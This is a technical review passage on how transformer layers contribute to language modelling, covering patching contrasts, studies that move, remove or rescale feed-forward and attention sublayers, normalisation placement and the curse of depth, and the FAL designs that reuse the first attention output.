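A patching result describes a contrast between two inputs. In "The capital of France is", replacing "France" with "Italy" reveals components that carry information about the country, while replacing "capital" with "currency" would reveal those that carry information about the relation. Neither replacement would reveal a component that raises the probability of a noun, because that component's output would be nearly the same in both runs. Ranking layers by one contrast therefore leaves out any computation that is the same for both prompts.

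The position patched affects the result as much as the contrast does. For the same 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, feed-forward sublayers have the larger effect at the subject's last token, and attention has the larger effect at the end of the prompt. Patching only one position could therefore lead to either conclusion about which sublayer matters more. Averaging the two positions wouldn't settle the question, because the late attention outputs partly carry what the earlier feed-forward sublayers wrote.

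The prompts are also unusual. Meng and colleagues, Geva and colleagues and Hochman and colleagues all selected facts that the model already gets right, in short sentences with a named subject and a single answer. Much of ordinary text has no such subject. When a model predicts "of" after "because", it has no fact to retrieve or distant name to attend to, and Chang and Bergen's work on word pairs suggests that weights near the bottom of the model account for much of the prediction. A band of layers that is decisive for predicting "Seattle" could be nearly irrelevant to predicting "of", and causal tracing on facts would not show this.

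## Training models with sublayers moved, removed or rescaled

Zhang and colleagues removed the first feed-forward sublayer from Llama 3 8B and found that the model depends heavily on it. But a model trained without that sublayer from the start can do well. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer model with no feed-forward sublayers in its first two layers and slightly larger ones in the other ten. Across six tests, it scored 4.7% better on average than a standard model with the same number of parameters.

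These results are compatible because the second model's weights developed without the missing sublayers. Removing a sublayer from a finished model tests whether the existing weights rely on it. Training a model without the sublayer instead tests whether parameters are useful at that depth when the other layers are free to learn the same function, so it shows little about what any existing model uses. Each variation also requires training a new model, so most of the evidence comes from small models and few repeated runs.

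### Concentrating feed-forward capacity in some layers

Ikeda and colleagues started from the Llama design, which uses pre-normalisation. They kept attention in every layer, but removed some of the feed-forward sublayers and widened the rest to keep the total number of parameters almost the same. The layers that still had feed-forward sublayers formed a single run at the bottom of the model ("first"), around its centre ("middle") or at the top ("final"). The run covered 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the layers.

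They did this for a 12-layer model with 285 million parameters and for 24-layer and 40-layer models with 570 million each. The training text was educational web pages, about 20 tokens per parameter. The six tests covered predicting Wikipedia text, predicting the last word of a passage, choosing a sensible continuation, recalling facts, answering science questions and physical common sense. For each test, the relative improvement is

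RI = 100 × (altered score − standard score) / standard score

with the sign reversed for perplexity, where lower is better. (Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so a 1% fall means a rise of about 0.01 in the average log probability.)

Models with feed-forward sublayers in only 10% or 30% of their layers did worse than the standard model on nearly every test, by up to 19% on Wikipedia perplexity. Ikeda and colleagues suggest that this leaves too few nonlinear steps, however wide each one is. With feed-forward sublayers in 70% or 90% of layers, most of the altered models did better than the standard one. The table shows the five best placements for each model, with their average relative improvement.

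| Rank | 12 layers, 285M | 24 layers, 570M | 40 layers, 570M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final 90%: +4.72 | Middle 70%: +1.81 | First 90%: +3.41 |
| 2 | Middle 90%: +4.35 | Final 90%: +1.34 | Middle 70%: +3.36 |
| 3 | Middle 70%: +3.78 | Middle 50%: +0.70 | Middle 90%: +2.62 |
| 4 | Final 70%: +1.94 | Middle 90%: +0.26 | First 70%: +2.35 |
| 5 | Middle 50%: +1.37 | Final 70%: +0.12 | First 50%: +2.15 |

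Ikeda and colleagues recommend the middle 70% of layers, the only placement in the top three for all three models, but it ranks first only in the 24-layer model. The other strong placements shift from near the top of the 12-layer model to near the bottom of the 40-layer one. Depth may not be the only reason for this shift, because the 40-layer model was also narrower and trained with a lower learning rate.

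They then tried the 70% placements on a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters. The middle placement improved the average by 1.29%, compared with 0.69% for the first placement and 0.52% for the final one. The absolute gains are small. Wikipedia perplexity improved by 1.09%, and accuracy on factual questions rose by about 0.6 percentage points from the standard model's 19.6%.

Longer training supports the result for the small model but not for the large one. At 12 layers, the middle placement stayed 3.1 to 4.3% ahead of the standard model, even with eight times as much text. The first placement, which has no feed-forward sublayers in the top four layers, was always behind. At 1.2 billion parameters, a new learning-rate schedule turned the middle placement's gain of 1.29% into a loss of 0.70% on a similar amount of text. With four times as much text, the middle placement was 0.04% ahead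 of the standard model and the final placement was 0.62% ahead. These figures have no reported spread across repeated runs, so the 1.2-billion-parameter results provide little evidence for any particular placement.

### From placements to scores for single layers

Ikeda and colleagues also used the 15 altered versions of each model to estimate how important feed-forward capacity is at each layer. If a version lacks feed-forward sublayers in n layers and has an average relative improvement of RI, each of those n layers gets a score of

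−RI / n

For example, the 40-layer model with feed-forward sublayers only in its top half did 2.04% worse than the standard model. Each of the 20 layers without one therefore gets 2.04 / 20 = 0.102. A layer's raw importance is the average of these scores over all the versions in which it had no feed-forward sublayer. Finally, they subtract the mean over all layers and divide by the standard deviation:

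importance = (raw importance − mean) / standard deviation

Scores were positive for layers 3 to 10 in the 12-layer model, 7 to 18 in the 24-layer model and 5 to 28 in the 40-layer model, counting from 1. The first and last layers were below average in every model.

Some layers must have negative standardised scores unless all layers have equal raw importance, so a layer with a negative score can still be useful. Suppose ten layers have a raw importance of 0.10 and two have 0.08. The standardised scores are +0.45 for the ten and −2.24 for the two, even though all twelve are useful, and nearly equally so.

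The formula also has a bias towards middle layers that would remain even if the placement of feed-forward sublayers made no difference. In the 12-layer model, for example, every version with one feed-forward sublayer (the 10% versions) might then do 11% worse than the standard model, and every version with ten (the 90% versions) 2% better. Layer 5 has no feed-forward sublayer in any of the three 10% versions but has one in all the 90% versions, so, ignoring the other ratios, its raw importance would be 11 / 11 = 1. Layer 1 lacks one in two of the 10% versions, which would score 1 each, and in two of the 90% versions, which would score −2 / 2 = −1 each, so its average would be 0.

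Middle layers would therefore score higher than the ends even if all layers were equally good places for feed-forward capacity. This bias is nearly symmetrical, so it doesn't explain why the positive band lies lower in the 40-layer model. The band is lower there because the "first" placements did better. Comparing placements that cover the same share of layers gives more reliable evidence for the general claim about middle layers than the scores do.

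### Attention at the bottom, feed-forward at the top

In an earlier study, *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, Press, Smith and Levy (2019) shuffled the 16 attention and 16 feed-forward sublayers of a 16-layer language model into 20 random orders, without changing the sublayers' sizes. They trained a new model for each order on WikiText-103, which contains about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Seven of the 20 models had a perplexity at least as good as the standard model's average of 18.65.

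They also trained 20 models with random numbers of each kind of sublayer but the same total number of parameters. Four of these beat the average of the standard models, and the best had 12 attention and 18 feed-forward sublayers. Neither kind was more common overall in the better models. But across the two experiments, models that beat the standard average tended to have more attention sublayers in the bottom half and more feed-forward sublayers in the top half.

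Press and colleagues turned this pattern into a design they call the sandwich transformer. With s for an attention sublayer and f for a feed-forward one, its order is

sᵏ (sf)ⁿ⁻ᵏ fᵏ

where n is the number of sublayers of each kind. The best version of the 16-layer model had k = 6, so it began with six extra attention sublayers, continued with ten ordinary layers and ended with six extra feed-forward sublayers. The table compares sandwich models with standard ones on several tasks, with k tuned for each language-modelling task.

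| Task and measure | Standard model, with spread over five runs | Sandwich model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.63 ± 0.26 | 17.96 |
| Books, perplexity | 11.89 ± 0.35 | 10.83 |
| text8, bits per character | 1.080 ± 0.010 | 1.076 |
| enwik8, bits per character | 0.975 ± 0.001 | 0.968 |
| English–German translation, BLEU (higher is better) | 28.74 ± 0.15 | 28.45 to 28.81 |

The improvement corresponds to a rise in average log probability of 0.037 on WikiText-103 and 0.093 on books. The WikiText-103 gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because five sandwich models trained from different random starting points averaged 17.98 on the development text, with a standard deviation of only 0.10. Press and colleagues also kept the training settings chosen for the standard model, which if anything favoured the standard order. But the gain on character-level text was tiny or within the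 usual variation, and translation did not improve. Press and colleagues could not explain the gains or why they depended on the task.

The most extreme order, with all 16 attention sublayers before all 16 feed-forward ones, had a perplexity of 18.82, within the five standard runs' range of 18.25 to 19.13. Geva and colleagues described factual recall in which feed-forward sublayers add a subject's attributes to the stream before attention copies them. This model can't recall facts that way because no attention comes after its first feed-forward sublayer. It would have to bring the subject's name to the last position first and retrieve the fact there, or store the fact in its attention weights. It may be worse at factual recall, which average perplexity on Wikipedia doesn't measure separately. Even so, several orders of attention and feed-forward sublayers, including the usual alternation,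 seem to predict text about equally well.

Ikeda and colleagues' results for models of 12 to 16 layers broadly agree with this. Both studies found that a model can do without feed-forward sublayers at the very bottom, and that concentrating them higher up helps somewhat. Ikeda and colleagues' 40-layer results fit this pattern less well. Only Press and colleagues moved attention, so only their study tests whether more attention near the bottom helps.

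### How pre-normalisation weakens later layers

The position of the normalisation step also affects which layers matter. Pre-normalisation rescales only the copy of the residual stream that each sublayer receives, so the stream itself can keep growing.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of this growth. Suppose L layers each write a vector of length 1, in independent random directions. The squared length of their sum contains each write's own squared length, plus dot products between pairs of writes that average zero. Therefore

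E‖h_L‖² = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = L

and the stream is about √L long. To have as much influence on the stream as everything before it, layer L + 1 must write a vector about √L long.

After four such writes, the stream has length 2, and a new perpendicular write of length 1 turns it by 27 degrees. After 64 writes, the stream has length 8, and the same write turns it by only 7 degrees. The write therefore hardly changes the next sublayer's input, as with the small upper-layer writes in Llama 3.1 70B.

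The argument concerns indirect effects. If layer 4 and layer 64 add the same vector to the residual stream, they have the same direct effect on the logits, because the final normalisation scales everything in the stream by the same factor.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that pre-normalisation is the main reason nearly half the layers of current models are less effective than expected. They report the pattern in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In their account, the variance of the stream's entries, which is closely related to its squared length, grows exponentially with depth. According to *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), a late layer's output in a very deep model is therefore almost the same as its input, and training changes the layer very little. That paper's experiments varied depth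 while holding width fixed. Deeper models had higher final variance, and their individual layers were less useful and easier to interchange.

Late layers lose influence only if their writes shrink relative to the stream, as in the derivation with writes of constant length. Exponential growth of the stream isn't enough to cause this. If every write were a fifth as long as the stream and perpendicular to it, the stream's squared length would grow exponentially, by 4% per write, but each write would still turn the stream by 11 degrees.

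### Rescaling the input or normalising the stream

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, so layer 4 receives its input at half size and layer 64 at one-eighth. This slows the growth of the residual stream. If each layer's output shrinks by the same factor as its input, the stream's squared length after 64 layers is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64, or about 4.7, instead of 64.

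The benefit to later layers is less obvious. In the same example, layer 64 adds a vector of length 0.125 to a stream of length 2.2, a relative size of 0.06, compared with about 0.13 without the rescaling. Any increase in the later layers' importance must therefore come from what the weights learn during training.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) credits rescaling with improving later layers' contribution, but its own rescaled models showed no discernible benefit over standard ones on three measures of how much a model uses its depth. Models grown by adding layers during training did use their later layers more, both with and without rescaling, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The training procedure can therefore change how much a model uses its later layers even when the finished architecture is the same.

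The clearest evidence that normalisation affects which layers matter comes from *Mix-LN* (2024), which trained small Llama-style models with 130 million parameters. One used pre-normalisation, and another used post-normalisation, an older design that normalises the stream itself after each addition:

h′ = Norm(h + a)

In the pre-normalised model, removing any single layer after the first usually did negligible damage. In the post-normalised model, removing early layers did little damage, but the last three of the 12 layers were critical. Gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights, followed a similar pattern at the start of training, with larger values in the early layers under pre-normalisation and in the late layers under post-normalisation.

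Post-normalisation favours late layers because repeated normalisation can shrink what earlier layers wrote. Suppose the stream always has length 1, and each sublayer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1. The sum has length √2, so normalising it divides everything already in the stream by √2. After ten more additions, an early write is 1/32 of its original size. The sublayers near the top therefore make up most of the final stream, unless the earlier ones write much longer vectors or later ones reinforce what the earlier ones wrote.

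Late layers may be easy to remove because of pre-normalisation rather than the task of predicting language. Mix-LN compares small models, and removal measures total effects, but the reversal it reports is hard to explain if late layers are inherently unimportant.

### Adding more layers

*LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a design for very deep models, tested models of up to 512 layers. The loss of ordinary pre-normalised models kept improving up to 256 layers, which suggests that their late layers do something useful, but it got worse at 512. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, and plain post-normalisation failed to train at 192 layers or more. LayerRoPE itself improved almost all the way to 512, although that last result comes from a single run. Trying many learning rates for each method didn't change the overall pattern.

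Extra pre-normalised layers thus still seem to help at the depths of the models in the removal studies, which had at most about 80 layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers a possible explanation for how these layers can help and yet be so easy to remove. It found that the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. It suggests that this is probably because many layers perform similar functions and average out each other's errors, much as averaging many noisy measurements gives a better estimate than a single one.

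In a model like this, no single layer is essential. Going from 32 to 64 layers would halve the depth-related part of the loss, but going from 64 to 63 would raise that part by only 1.6%. This fits Gromov and colleagues' finding that the loss on ordinary text rose gradually as they removed layers. It's a less natural explanation for why Nepal and colleagues' models depended on single layers for mathematics.

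Other designs aim to make better use of depth by changing how a sublayer's output is combined with the residual stream. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) returns to post-normalisation but replaces the plain addition with a highway-style connection, which can weight the stream and the output differently. This lets the training signal reach the bottom layers, which plain post-normalisation often prevents. The design trained reliably with more than 1,000 layers and outperformed pre-normalisation at every depth compared, from 64 to 1,024 layers.

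### Reusing the first attention output

The evidence so far mostly concerns feed-forward sublayers or whole layers, but Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, studied attention to reduce communication between processors during training. In a standard layer, the feed-forward sublayer cannot run until the attention output is ready. They asked whether it needs that output, since the stream already contains the outputs of all earlier attention sublayers.

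In LLaMA2-7B, the inputs of neighbouring feed-forward sublayers were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.98 (1 means identical). The attention outputs varied more, with a similarity of 0.60. This suggests that one layer's attention output hardly changes the input of the feed-forward sublayer after it. Kim and colleagues then tested the connection by either removing all the attention sublayers or hiding each layer's attention output from the feed-forward sublayer in the same layer, while still adding it to the residual stream for later layers.

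Removing attention raised perplexity from 7.39 to 5,340, while removing the connections raised it to 892. Kim and colleagues emphasise how much better the second result is, but its increase in log perplexity is still about 73% as large as the first. The trained model clearly needs these connections, even though the inputs are similar.

A model trained without direct connections from attention to the feed-forward sublayer in the same layer can do almost as well as a standard one. Kim and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters in the parallel form, where both sublayers of a layer receive the same input. Its perplexity was 17.80, compared with 17.75 for the standard form. The models are different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is similar to the one for early feed-forward sublayers. When a layer's feed-forward sublayer doesn't receive that layer's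 attention output, later layers can apparently learn to process it.

#### Why the first attention sublayer stands out

Removing attention sublayers one at a time showed that the first is unusually important. In CodeLLaMA-34B, perplexity rose from 1.80 to 4.56 without the first, but only to 1.81 on average without one of the others. In LLaMA2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.39 to 34.37 without the first. The paper reports an average of 4.37 without one of the others, which would mean that removing a later sublayer greatly improved the model. This figure is probably an error, so the paper's claim that the first sublayer matters 7.9 times as much in this model is unreliable.

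The first attention sublayer also had larger gradients than the average later attention sublayer. A small change to its output affected the loss 5.9 times as much in LLaMA2-7B and 7.0 times as much in CodeLLaMA-34B. Gradients varied widely among the later sublayers, with standard deviations larger than their averages, so some of those sublayers probably had large gradients too.

Kim and colleagues compare this to the primacy effect in psychology, in which first impressions have a lasting influence. A more direct explanation may be that every later sublayer can respond to a change in the first attention output, whereas a change near the top affects only a few. The residual stream vector also usually has a smaller norm in the early layers, so a change of a given size alters its direction more. Neither reason implies that the first attention output contains more information about the next token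 than later ones do.

#### The redesigned model

Kim and colleagues used the first attention output, a₁, to replace the missing connections. In their first design, FAL, the feed-forward output is

m = FFN(Norm(h) + Norm(a₁))

instead of the usual FFN(Norm(h + a)). Each layer still computes its own attention output and adds it to the stream. Their second design, FAL+, keeps the usual connection and adds the first attention output to it:

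m = FFN(Norm(h + a) + Norm(a₁))

They trained models of two sizes on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| Model | Perplexity, 774M (36 layers) | Perplexity, 1.5B (48 layers) | Training time, 774M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 17.75 | 14.72 | 13.2 days |
| FAL | 17.55 | 14.23 | 8.6 days |
| FAL+ | 17.24 | 14.12 | 13.2 days |

FAL+ raised the average log probability by about 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.04 in the larger one. Kim and colleagues couldn't repeat their runs, so the 0.20 improvement from FAL in the smaller model may be within ordinary variation. One of their comparisons suggests this, because a model that kept the connection only in the first layer had a perplexity of 17.98, slightly worse than the 17.80 of the parallel model, which had no such connections.

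FAL's gains on other tasks are also uncertain. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average rose from 53.3 to 56.9. But one test, about what pronouns refer to, accounts for 3.0 points of that 3.6-point gain, because the model's score on it rose from 40.4 to 64.4.

### Giving each earlier output its own weight

FAL is a limited form of the idea behind the 2026 attention-residual designs, in which each sublayer gives every earlier output its own learned weight.

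Learned weights would remove much of the disadvantage that a growing stream creates. Suppose 64 earlier outputs each have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. In a plain sum, each is one-eighth as long as the total. If a sublayer gives one of them a weight of 1 and the others 0.1, the chosen output is 78% as long as the total. A late layer could then respond strongly to one early output even if no layer in between preserved or amplified it.

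Experiments with FAL and FAL+ give some evidence that the first attention output is the most useful one to reuse. At every depth, the trained FAL models gave it between 0.58 and 1 times the weight on the current input. Kim and colleagues also tried reusing the second, third or later attention outputs in a 48-layer version of FAL+, and each gave a higher loss than the first. However, this model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so the ranking may differ for next-token prediction.
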